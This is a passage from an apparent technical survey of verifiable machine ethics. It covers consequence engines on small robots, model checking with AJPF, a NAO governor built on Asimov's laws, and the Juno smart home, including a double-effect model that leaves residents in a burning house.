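The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. Every half second, it takes the current positions and headings of everyone in the area and loops through the robot's possible next actions. For each action, it simulates the next ten seconds, scores the outcome for every person and for the robot, and passes the results to the controller. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* stresses that the engine only inhibits bad actions. The controller still selects from the rest.

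Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a likely fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, and the person falls. |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall. |
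| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, and the person falls. |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine keeps the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it keeps the actions with the least harmful outcome for the person. Here that leaves only "ahead right", so the robot causes a minor collision to prevent a fall. Winfield and colleagues note that this resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

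They tested the idea in a 220 by 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. The ethical robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and other e-pucks played the people. These other e-pucks could not detect the hole but steered away from obstacles, so the ethical robot could save one by getting in its way. The engine considered about 30 actions at a time, most of them points to drive to. To score so many, they replaced the simple numbers above with a weighted sum that favoured progress towards the robot's goal and, more strongly, movement towards anyone in danger.

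On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When one "person" was in danger, it rescued them in every run. The researchers then sent two "people" towards the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

In a 2014 blog post, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield attributes the 14 failures to "dithering". The robot set off towards one e-puck, switched to the other, and lost the time it needed to reach either. Nothing in the program favoured either e-puck, so the successful runs depended on small differences in where and when the e-pucks started. The researchers could have added a rule for choosing between them, but they thought the rule should come from ethicists, not engineers.

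### Filtering the actions

Tests on real robots can't show that the consequence engine picks the right action in untested situations. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. The original was a Python program without beliefs or plans, and AJPF needs Java, so they wrote a small language for consequence engines and reimplemented the case study in it. The prototype took less than a week. They also returned to separate scores for people and robots instead of the weighted sum.

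Their engine works through a list of the kinds of actor involved, most important first. For each kind, it keeps the actions that do the least harm and discards the others. Let *S*(*h*, *a*) be the total score of the outcomes that action *a* is predicted to have for actors of kind *h*. From a set of actions *A*, the engine keeps

best(*h*, *A*) = { *a* ∈ *A* : *S*(*h*, *a*) ≤ *S*(*h*, *a*′) for every other *a*′ ∈ *A* }

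It applies this step to each kind of actor in turn:

filter([ ], *A*) = *A*

filter(*h* :: *T*, *A*) = filter(*T*, best(*h*, *A*))

Here [ ] is the empty list, and *h* :: *T* is a list that starts with *h* and continues with *T*. (The paper calls the two functions *f*_me and *f*_ep, and gives them further arguments that stay the same throughout.)

When people are listed before robots, the engine compares "ahead left" and "ahead right" in the table by the person's scores first. These are 10 and 4, so it discards "ahead left". Only "ahead right" remains, so the robot's scores don't affect the result. If robots were listed first, the engine would compare the robot's scores, which are 0 for "ahead left" and 4 for "ahead right". It would keep "ahead left", and the person would fall.

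When several actions are equally good for people, the filter keeps them all in its first step and then compares them on the robot's own safety. The original rule stops after finding the actions least harmful to the person. If two actions both end in a light bump for the person, but one also drops the robot into the hole, the original rule keeps both, while the filter keeps only the one that avoids the hole. If several actions still remain after filtering, the controller takes the one that ends nearest the goal.

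The filter never trades harm to a person for a benefit to the robot, but it adds scores within one kind of actor. With the numbers above, an action that bumps into three people scores 12, which is worse than letting one person fall into the hole. This could not happen under the aircraft agent's plan order. Anyone who sets the scores has to consider their sums as well as their order.

### The check on a grid

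AJPF needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could not reach its goal in one move, so it had to pass to one side of the hole.

The program predicted the outcome of a move by drawing a line from the robot's square to the target. It predicted that the robot would fall if the line crossed the hole and collide with a person if the line crossed that person's square. It also predicted that anyone standing next to the hole would fall.

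AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but could not prove that people never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do. In one such case, human 2 is about to step into the hole, which lies directly between her and the robot. The robot moves in a straight line, so it would fall in before it reached her. This counterexample doesn't reveal a mistake in the engine's choice, since by then no move can save her.

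The researchers therefore looked for a property that covers only the cases where a rescue is possible. They changed the environment to report when each person was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to her. These reports did not affect the robot's behaviour and were added only so that a property could refer to them. The intended property is that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never afterwards believes that she has fallen in. Dennis and colleagues report proving this property for human 1 and the equivalent for human 2.

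### How far "always" reaches

The formula they printed has a different meaning. With the notation slightly simplified, it is

□(B *danger(h1)* ∧ B *path_to(h1)*) → □¬B *in_hole(h1)*

The first □ covers only the bracket that follows it. The formula therefore means that if human 1 is in danger and within reach at every moment of the run, as far as the robot believes, then the robot never believes she has fallen. To express the intended property, the □ has to cover the whole implication:

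□((B *danger(h1)* ∧ B *path_to(h1)*) → □¬B *in_hole(h1)*)

A run of three moments is enough to separate the two:

| Moment | Robot believes she is in danger | Robot believes it has a path | Robot believes she is in the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |

At moment 2 the robot could have saved her but did not. The intended formula is false on this run, because its condition is met at moment 2 and she is in the hole at moment 3. The printed formula is true. She was not in danger at moment 1, so the robot did not believe that she was in danger at every moment, and the formula's condition is not met.

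On the grid, the printed formula is vacuously true of any robot, even one that ignores people. Dennis and colleagues mention that the people had to make at least one move before the robot could tell that they were in danger, so the "if" part is false on every run. As with the aircraft properties, a companion check would reveal the problem.

The form □A → C is appropriate when the assumption is about the whole run, as in the gate example, where the engineer assumed that the sensor repeatedly reports an empty gateway. A condition that may arise at one moment and call for a response needs □(A → C), or □(A → □C) if the result has to last.

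The misplaced bracket may be only a typo in the paper, and AJPF may have been given the correct formula. It makes no difference for human 1. The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, the probabilistic checker, which found that she never falls. So □¬B *in_hole(h1)* holds unconditionally, and both versions of the property follow from it. Human 2 falls in some runs, so the claim about her depends on which formula AJPF checked.

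### Why the grid and the arena disagree

PRISM put the probability that human 2 falls at 0.71875. This is exactly 23/32, because PRISM calculates from the 50 per cent chances in the model and does not estimate from a sample of runs. The results are far from those of the trials with two e-pucks in danger:

| | Grid model | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person stays out of the hole | always | 58% (19 of 33 runs) |
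| Both stay out | 28% | 9% (3 of 33 runs) |

Most of the risk to human 2 comes from the way the robot breaks ties. At the start nobody is visibly in danger, so every move that avoids the hole and the people is equally ethical, and the robot takes the one that ends nearest its goal, which is always the same far corner. By the time both people are in danger, the hole lies between the robot and human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. They also list as a limitation that the engine simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move leads to a situation in which every remaining choice is harmful.

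The grid is also much cruder than the arena. The robot on the grid can reach any square in one step, so it never runs out of time, whereas an e-puck needs time to drive there. The e-pucks that played the people moved steadily towards the hole, and their runs differed because of small variations in timing and direction. On the grid, the people advance or stay put at random.

The model leaves out the fault that decided 14 of the 33 physical runs, because a robot that arrives in a single step can't waste time switching between two people. No property checked on the grid could have exposed this dithering, so an engineer who relied on the proofs alone would not have known about it. Model checking could find it only if the grid included travel time and an engine that reconsiders on the way.

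### Checking the engine on its own

These discrepancies come from the grid, not the engine, so Dennis and colleagues also verified the engine on its own. They removed the hole, the robot and the people, and gave the engine four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄. For each action, the verification environment returned any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. AJPF explored all 16 combinations for each action, or 16⁴ = 65,536 for the four actions together. The proof therefore applies to any surroundings in which these are the possible outcomes, including situations the grid could not produce.

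The engine had no beliefs for a property to refer to, so the researchers made it store the predicted outcomes and the selected actions as beliefs. They could then prove that if the engine selects *a*₁ and predicts that the human will fall into the hole, it predicts the same for the other three actions. In symbols, with *ce* for the consequence engine, this is

□((B(*ce*, *selected(a₁)*) ∧ B(*ce*, *outcome(a₁, human_hole)*)) → (B(*ce*, *outcome(a₂, human_hole)*) ∧ B(*ce*, *outcome(a₃, human_hole)*) ∧ B(*ce*, *outcome(a₄, human_hole)*)))

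As printed, the □ again covers only what comes before the arrow, but the description in words makes the intended meaning clear. The result depends on the scores as well as the code. If a programmer had accidentally scored a collision as worse than a fall, AJPF would have returned a counterexample in which the engine lets somebody fall into the hole to avoid bumping into her.

Dennis and colleagues proved similar properties for the other outcomes. For instance, if the selected action drops the robot into the hole, every other action drops the robot or the human into the hole or involves the human in a collision. They conclude that the engine follows the intended order of priorities.

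The properties leave the same kind of gap as those for the aircraft agent. A faulty engine could select *a*₁, which causes a collision with the human and drops the robot into the hole, when the other three actions cause only the collision with the human. The robot's fall does nothing to protect the human. Yet the properties about the robot and about human collisions both hold, because every alternative also involves the human in a collision. To exclude this fault, an engineer would need a property stating that when two actions are equally bad for people, the engine selects the one that is better for the robot.

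The University of Liverpool's *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2014), a post on the project blog, describes the work as "only preliminary" and the scenario with the four actions as "very abstract". The abstraction is useful because the group wanted to check the ranking, and modelling the rest of the robot would only add states. However, the proof assumes that every predicted outcome is correct.

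### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

The next system still used prediction, but its decisions were easier to separate and check. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) say they learned from the earlier verification how hard it is to extract an accurate model of ethical reasoning from a Python program when that reasoning is tightly embedded in the rest of the code. A later Bristol robot also combined its measurements into a single weighted score, which is hard for people to interpret, and arbitrary numbers can make a model checker's search enormous. The 2019 robot keeps the measurements separate and uses a BDI agent to compare them.

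The robot's ordinary controller proposes tasks, which in this case are places to walk to. An ethical governor then deals with them in five steps:

1. It simulates each task to predict how close the person and the robot will come to danger.
2. If the person would come too close in every case, it asks a planner for ways to intervene.
3. The planner suggests three points on the person's predicted path: the earliest one that the robot can reach in time, and two further along.
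4. The governor simulates these as well.
5. It ranks all the tasks and passes the best one on for execution.

A log records each step so people can reconstruct the decision afterwards. The planner lets the governor start a rescue that the controller never proposed, which Arkin's governor could not do. The first consequence engine made rescues possible by having the controller offer every point on a grid as an option, which Bremner and colleagues consider impractical in most settings.

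The ranking follows Asimov's three laws in order. The first protects people from harm, the second requires obedience unless this conflicts with the first, and the third requires the robot to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and well known, not because they consider them a viable code of ethics. To compare two tasks, the agent asks:

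- Which one keeps the person further from danger?
- If there is no difference, which takes the robot closer to the place a human ordered it to go?
- If there is still no difference, which keeps the robot further from danger?

The researchers added a last step for tasks that tie on all three laws. If the person is already close to danger, the agent prefers the shorter walk, because it could fall over while walking. Otherwise, it prefers the longer wait at the meeting point, which leaves more room for errors in the prediction.

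The agent ignores differences in distance when both distances are above the danger threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the person 2 metres from danger ties with one that leaves her 3 metres away, and the agent moves on to the next criterion. But 1.2 metres beats 1 metre, because both are below the threshold. The thresholds are therefore part of the ethics, since raising the one for the robot's own danger would make the robot more inclined to protect itself.

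The agent is written in BDIPython, a library the group created because roboticists know Python but rarely know agent languages. Beliefs are entries in a Python dictionary, and each rule has one function for its guard and another for its body. A rule can also pick the best of several options by comparing every pair. If no option beats all the others, the rule doesn't apply and the agent selects nothing. Otherwise, the agent stores the winner as the belief *current_task*, which the lower layer uses to determine where the robot walks.

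### Experiments with two humanoid robots

Bremner and colleagues tested the governor on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO in place of the person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two objects, A and B, and A was dangerous. The second NAO walked at about 2 cm per second and the ethical robot at about 4, so the ethical robot had time to intervene. The researchers switched off the tie-breaking rules in every experiment except the last.

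| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The person stands still. The robot's own goal is A. | It went to B, which is safe. |
| Obedience | The person stands still and has ordered the robot to A. | It went to A despite the danger. |
| Rescue | The person walks towards A. The robot's own goal is B. | It blocked the person's way, then went to B. |
| Rescue and obedience | The person walks towards A and has ordered the robot there too. | It blocked the person's way, then went to A. |
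| Rescue with tie-breaking | As in the rescue, with smaller danger thresholds. | It met the person closer to A, then went to B. |

In the rescue, the agent used the ranking to choose among five options: the two objects and three points on the person's path. Going to A, B or the last of the three points would have let the person come too close to A. The other two points were equally good for the person, and no human had given an order, so the agent chose the one further from danger to itself.

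The simulation mispredicted how long the walk would take, and the robot approached the person from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The rescue still succeeded because the robot recalculated about once a second. With the tie-breaking rules on, the agent chose a meeting point that allowed a longer wait, and the robot got onto the path in time, but the meeting was much closer to the dangerous object.

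Bremner and colleagues report one trial for each experiment, which they describe as representative of several, and give no success rates, so the experiments are demonstrations more than measurements. They also did not repeat the case in which the first robot had dithered between two people in danger. Asimov's laws offer no way to choose between the two people.

### Checking every ranking

AJPF cannot run Python, so Bremner and colleagues wrote a program that translates a BDIPython agent into Java data structures. AJPF then checks this model of the agent rather than the Python program itself, so the method loses the main benefit of program model checking but is just as slow. They acknowledge this and recommend a model checker for Python itself.

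The verification environment compares tasks without modelling distances. For each law and each pair of tasks, it reports which task is better or that they tie. For walking distance and waiting time, it reports which task is better, with no ties. It also decides at random whether the person is close to danger. Two tasks allow up to 2 × 3³ × 2² = 216 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which raises the maximum to about 2.5 million.

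The researchers wrote one property for each law, here for *task1* compared with *task2*:

- **First law:** If *task1* is the current task, it does not put the person in significant danger, or *task2* puts the person in greater danger.
- **Second law:** If *task1* is the current task and leaves the robot further from its ordered destination than *task2* would, then *task2* puts the person in more danger.
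- **Third law:** If *task1* is the current task and puts the robot in more danger than *task2* would, then *task2* leaves the robot further from its ordered destination or puts the person in more danger.

Together, these three properties are stronger than the aircraft properties. If the agent wrongly selects *task1*, then *task2* is better on the first law where the two tasks differ. The property for that law then fails, because it allows the worse task to be selected only if that task does better on a more important law, and the tasks tie on all the more important laws. The properties therefore capture the order of the laws exactly, apart from the tie-breaking rules.

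The printed formulas are less reliable than this description. The symbol for comparing tasks has to mean "worse" in the formula for the first law and "better" in the formula for the second. The formulas also refer to a belief called *current_plan*, while the agent's rules store *current_task*. If the files given to AJPF contained the same mismatch, all three properties would hold vacuously. The names were more likely mixed up in writing the paper, but a companion check would show whether the files were affected.

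With two tasks, AJPF verified each property in under a minute. With three, the model grew so large that the researchers stopped the run after a week. They also tried to prove that the agent eventually selects one of the three tasks, but AJPF quickly returned a counterexample. The environment had reported circular rankings, for example that *task1* needs a shorter walk than *task2*, *task2* a shorter one than *task3*, and *task3* a shorter one than *task1*. No task beats both others, so the agent selects nothing.

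Real distances can't form such a circle. The researchers therefore restricted the environment to consistent rankings, in which a task that beats a second task also beats everything the second one beats. This removed the false alarm and enough of the search for AJPF to finish. It took about three days to prove that the agent eventually selects a task. The times for the three laws, on a four-core 3.4 GHz iMac with 8 GB of memory, were:

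| Property | Two tasks (1,192 states) | Three tasks, consistent rankings (1,708,076 states) |
|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 s | 64 h 10 min |
| Second law | 48 s | 72 h 33 min |
| Third law | 52 s | 76 h 19 min |

Adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400. The restriction is well justified, since Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the comparisons are consistent. They also assume that no two tasks ever have the same value on any measurement. If two tasks tied at every step, neither would beat the other and the agent would again select nothing. The proof that the agent always selects a task does not cover that case.

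Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But the agent ranks the planner's tasks together with the controller's, and in the rescue experiments it ranked five. The result very probably extends to five tasks, because an agent that selects a task only if it beats every other will be right about each pair. However, this is an argument about the code that AJPF did not check.

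The group believes the NAO is the first formally verified ethical robot, though a footnote limits the claim to a simple laboratory scenario. AJPF verified a model of the component that ranks tasks. It did not check the simulator, whose timing was visibly off in the rescue, or the planner, which has only one way to intervene. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that the work showed the program following its ethical preferences but did not establish whether those preferences matched the values of the people affected.

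## A smart home whose ethical rules change with context

The NAO robot ranks harms the same way wherever it is. In a home, the right choice can depend on the time of day and on what the residents are doing. People want light in the evening but not while they sleep, and going outdoors at midnight is acceptable if the house is on fire. The aircraft agent had a list of concerns for each phase of flight, but its designers assumed that only one phase applied at a time. In a home, several contexts can overlap, such as night, noisy children and a fire.

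*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes Juno, a BDI agent that revises its ethical rules when its beliefs about the context change. Juno makes ethical judgements using HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that assesses actions under several philosophical theories. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) argues that a robot should be able to apply more than one theory, because an action that several theories permit is likely to be acceptable to more people, and the robot can ask for help when the theories conflict.

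HERA works from a causal model, which lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. Each consequence has a mechanism that determines when it occurs. For example,

`people_can_see := day ∨ lights_on`

means that people can see if it is day or the lights are on. The model also assigns utilities, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. HERA counts *x* as a cause of *y* if both are true and *y* would have been false without *x*.

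In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Nallur objects that a person has to build this model in advance and that the agent cannot modify it in a new environment. Juno partly removes this limitation, because it can change the model's values, goals and facts, but only in ways somebody has written down beforehand. It cannot change the mechanisms. If the residents fit blackout blinds, so that daylight no longer lets them see, a person still has to edit the model.

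### Guards and updates

A context in Juno consists of a guard and an update. The guard is a logical formula, such as *night*, that Juno evaluates against its belief base. If the guard is true, the update can change utilities, change whether an outcome helps or harms somebody, and add goals or background facts.

In an example from Dennis and colleagues, being able to see adds 10 to utility by default, and using electricity subtracts 1. The table shows how two contexts change the utilitarian choice about the lights.

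| Context | Update | Lights off | Lights on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 | on |
| day | adds the fact that people can see | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | off |
| night | makes being able to see worth 0 | 0 | −1 | off |

If, say, the clock has failed and the agent believes neither *day* nor *night*, the first row applies and the agent turns the lights on, even at noon. In the fuller case study, the evening guard is "night and people are awake", and being able to see has value again.

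Juno applies every update to the default model, not to the model left over from the previous context. A goal that the fire context adds therefore disappears when the agent stops believing that there is a fire. If several guards are true, Juno applies the updates one after another. The order could matter if two updates set the same utility to different values, so Dennis and colleagues require that contexts set the same value if they can overlap. Suppose the night context set the utility of leaving the house to −5, because leaving wakes the children, and the fire context set it to 0. Fires can happen at night, so the designer would have to narrow the night guard to "night and no fire". The requirement does not cover goals, so two contexts could still add goals that no single action achieves.

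In each reasoning cycle, Juno reads its sensors, draws inferences, rebuilds the model and passes it to HERA. HERA returns the permissible actions, and Juno selects one and carries it out. If no action is permissible, Juno does nothing, which doesn't require HERA's approval.

### Utilitarian and Kantian tests

Under HERA's utilitarian test, an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total utility. In the case study, the utilitarian house leaves everything off on a normal day, turns on the lights in the evening and evacuates if there is a fire. If the children are noisy while a parent is trying to watch television or wrap presents, it switches on the games console to keep them quiet.

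The Kantian test comes from *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018). Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. In the version that Juno uses, an action treats someone as a means if it affects them, for better or worse, on the way to its goal. Anyone treated as a means must also benefit from one of the action's goals. An action can fail the test even if it makes everybody happier. In one of the paper's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing Alice happy will please Celia. This is impermissible because Alice's happiness is not among Bob's goals.

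The children in the smart home are in Alice's position. They enjoy the console, but its purpose is to let the parent watch television, which doesn't benefit them. The Kantian house therefore leaves the console off. It switches the console on if the parent is wrapping presents, because the model treats the wrapping as benefiting the children.

The Kantian test can only rule out actions. On a quiet evening, it allows the house to turn on the lights but also to evacuate everyone for no reason. It may also permit ignoring an emergency, as in Lindner and Bentzen's example of a man who lets a woman drown. He passes the test because he does not use her for anything, so Lindner and Bentzen suggest an extra principle that favours the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Dennis and colleagues instead used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions the Kantian test allows.

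### What the fire property covers

The team used AJPF to prove one safety property of the house:

□(B(*fire*) → ◇D(*evacuate*))

D(*evacuate*) means that the agent has attempted to evacuate the house. The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it has already attempted an evacuation or does so later. The verification environment varied which guards were true, so the search covered every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, including a fire that starts while a parent is wrapping presents at night.

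The property held for both reasoners, but the Kantian result depends on the utilitarian reasoner that makes the final choice. If the Kantian house had picked at random among the permitted actions, AJPF would probably have found a run in which it kept choosing something other than evacuation.

B(*fire*) refers to the agent's belief, so the property holds in a burning house if a dead smoke detector leaves the agent unaware of the fire. D(*evacuate*) refers to an attempt, so the property also holds if the door is jammed or the residents sleep through the alarm. The property does not forbid false alarms either, so an agent that tried to evacuate the house every few minutes would satisfy it.

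The way AJPF checked the formula implies a deadline, measured in reasoning cycles, though the formula itself doesn't state one. If the environment can withdraw the fire report at any time, then on some runs the agent believes there is a fire for just one cycle. An agent that evacuates only when it believes there is a fire has to evacuate in that cycle, or the property fails. But the model contains no clock, so the proof doesn't show how long a cycle takes. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a lighting controller that checks the house every 10 minutes, which would be much too slow for a fire.

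### The house that would not evacuate

HERA can also apply the principle of double effect, and with this theory the house stayed put in a fire. Dennis and Fisher first published the example in 2024, partly because the team behind Juno could not agree on a solution. The principle originated in Catholic theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it sometimes permits causing serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. In a standard example, a bomber may attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, but may not kill civilians to demoralise the enemy.

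HERA breaks the principle down into five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad.
2. No intended consequence is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The total utility is positive.

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified model of the house with these mechanisms:

`lights_on := turn_lights_on`

`people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight`

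`people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see`

`people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house`

Having the lights on has utility −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has utility 10. We treat everything else as having utility 0. The intended consequence of turning on the lights is that they are on, and that of an evacuation attempt is that people leave. The printed model has no mechanism connecting the fire to danger in the house, so we assume that the house is dangerous. We also assume that it is dark outside.

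The house has four options. If it turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation, the total utility is 10 − 1 = 9. Turning on the lights alone gives −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark gives 0, because nobody can see to leave. Doing neither also gives 0. A utilitarian house would therefore do both.

Double effect rules out the combination. The lights let people see, so they can leave and be safe. Without the lights nobody would be safe, so a bad effect, the lights being on, is a means to a good one, which condition 4 forbids. The other three options fail too, because none has a positive total. With no permissible action left, Juno does nothing, which avoids a harm of 1 but leaves the residents in a dark, burning house.

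Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4, but conditions 2 and 3 also fail in the printed model. Condition 2 fails because having the lights on is an intended consequence with negative utility. Condition 3 fails because neither intended consequence is good. The other intended consequence, people leaving, has no utility of its own, and the model does not list people being safe as intended. The printed model is a simplified version, so the full model may have differed.

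### Possible repairs

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to treat electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. Having the lights on would then be neutral, and the cost of 1 would attach to a new outcome that doesn't contribute to the escape. The lights example in the 2021 article already attaches the cost to electricity consumption. The table shows how this fix affects the combined action, and what happens if the designer also lists people's safety as an intended consequence.

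| Condition | Printed model | Cost moved to electricity use | Safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | holds | holds | holds |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | fails | holds | holds |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | fails | fails | holds |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | fails | holds | holds |
| 5. Positive total | holds | holds | holds |

The proposed repair is not enough for the model as printed, and both changes are necessary. The table follows Dennis and Fisher's wording of condition 2, which allows neutral intended consequences, as does Lindner and colleagues' definition. Their printed formula requires every intended consequence to be strictly good, so even the last version would fail it. Dennis and Fisher's formula for condition 4 is also stricter than the original. It forbids a bad outcome from causing anything that is not itself bad, so the lights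 would fail this condition merely because they let people see.

Moving the negative utility has a drawback, because a designer could excuse other bad means in the same way. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that tells the elderly Mr Smith it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (utility −1), which motivates him to exercise and so makes him healthy (utility 5). The principle forbids the lie for the same reason it forbids the lights. But if the designer made the false belief neutral and added "Mr Smith is deceived" as a further consequence worth −1, the principle would permit the lie. Philosophers face a similar difficulty, the problem of closeness, because it is often unclear whether a harm is part of someone's means or only a side effect.

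Another solution is to apply the ban on bad means only to serious harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the doctrine of double effect as concerning morally grave harms, and notes that surgeons may amputate a limb to save a life. But Lindner and Bentzen take the doctrine "strictly speaking" to rule out any negative means, including amputation. If the ban covered only grave harms, a small electricity bill would still count towards the total but would not make an escape impermissible. The designer would then have to decide where grave harm begins, and whether the lie to Mr Smith qualifies.

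Juno also allows the quick fix of making the lights free whenever there is a fire. Once safety is an intended consequence, the house would evacuate. But the fault would remain in every other context. If a resident needed light to avoid a broken stair, the house would still not turn it on.

### Two kinds of ethical property

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have verified into two categories. Implementation properties are meant to show that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for instance that it always selects the option the theory ranks as least unethical. The checks on the NAO robot's use of Asimov's laws fall into this category. Scenario properties are meant to show that the designers chose the right rules. Somebody decides what the agent should do in a given situation, and the checker determines whether the agent does it. The fire property is a scenario property,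 and so is the requirement that the aircraft land on a road only if no empty field is available.

They compare this division to the one between verification and validation in software engineering. Verification checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system.

The smart home shows why both kinds of property are necessary. One implementation property, which follows from Juno's reasoning cycle, is that whenever the agent acts, HERA has judged the action permissible, unless the action is to do nothing. A home that does nothing in a fire satisfies this property on every run. It applies double effect correctly, so a more thorough check of the reasoner would find no bug. The fire property fails, however, and the counterexample would show the engineer which combination of contexts is responsible.

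If the designer had listed safety as intended but left the penalty on the lights, the house would evacuate its occupants by day, when nobody needs the lights, but not at night. A fire drill at noon would not expose this error, so verification should cover both contexts.

A program can satisfy a scenario property without any ethical reasoning, for example by having a single rule to evacuate if it believes there is a fire. Scenario properties also require an agreed answer, which dilemmas lack. Dennis and Fisher mention the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. People disagree about such cases, and small changes in the story change their judgements.

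### Whether stakeholder approval is enough

Given this disagreement, some researchers would let the people affected by a system decide. Designers ask these stakeholders for their values, write them down explicitly, and have the stakeholders approve the result. Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample to the argument that such a system is correct by construction and needs no further verification.

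Each statement in the model looks reasonable on its own: lights use electricity, people need to see in order to leave, safety is worth far more than a small bill, and bad means are forbidden. The failure appears only when someone works out what these statements imply together. Dennis and Fisher, who have years of experience with such systems, did not notice it when they wrote the model. They expect that many stakeholders would miss it too, even if the designers translated the model into plain language.

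This is a convincing argument against relying on approval of the model. However, Dennis and Fisher did not show the model to any stakeholders, so the example shows only that experts can overlook the problem. It also does not count against approval of the system's behaviour. A resident who saw that the system would do nothing about a fire at night would object at once. The objection would supply a scenario property, which a model checker could then test in every context. Approval and verification therefore serve different purposes. The Juno team knew exactly why the house refused to evacuate but could not agree on what to change, so people still have to make decisions after a counterexample is found.

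Approval can also go out of date. In the 2021 article, Dennis and colleagues expect residents to change the rules over time, for example as their attitude to screen time shifts. Residents can simply try out changes on minor matters, but this would be dangerous for fire safety, so Dennis and colleagues suggest using a model checker to show residents a situation in which their change breaks a requirement. Some requirements come from law or society and should hold whatever the residents prefer. Dennis and Fisher add that a system learning its users' values could store them as explicit rules, verify itself again against standard scenarios, and flag any conflict.

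*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing to fix only the legal and safety limits in advance and have the system collect, negotiate and revise ethical preferences while it runs. Designers would specify this process rather than the preferences themselves. In the smart home, the rules on evacuation would be fixed and those on the games console negotiable. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a working system, but its division suggests proving before deployment that no set of preferences the system could acquire would stop it from evacuating. In Juno, the check would have to vary the utilities as well as the contexts.

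Approval also depends on whom the designers ask. A parent and a child might well approve different rules for the console. In their ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues raise the question of whom to ask, and also what should happen if the encoding fails to capture people's values.

### Uncertain outcomes and changing weights

In Juno's model, an evacuation attempt always succeeds if people can see. In a real fire, the stairs may be full of smoke, and waiting behind a closed door may be safer. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Pereira and colleagues note that the earlier planning methods of Lindner, Dennis and colleagues assume that outcomes are certain. The planner from Kolker, Pereira and colleagues assigns a probability to each outcome and plans several steps ahead.

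One example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16 per cent chance of surviving. If he steals the insulin, both will probably live, but either or both may die. With each death worth −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing −5, so maximising expected utility favours stealing, while a rule that forbids any theft favours waiting. Stakeholders can rank one of these theories above the other, in which case the higher-ranked theory decides, or rank them equally.

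If they rank them equally, the planner uses a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) had earlier adapted for single decisions. Each choice is judged in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes, to see whether it was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can still defend the choice because the chance was worth taking, but if they take the apple, they have passed up a good chance of something much better. The planner weights such objections by the probability of each outcome and picks the course of action least open to them.

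For the smart home, probabilities would affect the fire property itself. A house that always attempts an evacuation satisfies the property even when smoke on the stairs makes leaving more dangerous than staying. The engineer would need to decide which fires call for evacuation, based on estimates that could change from minute to minute.

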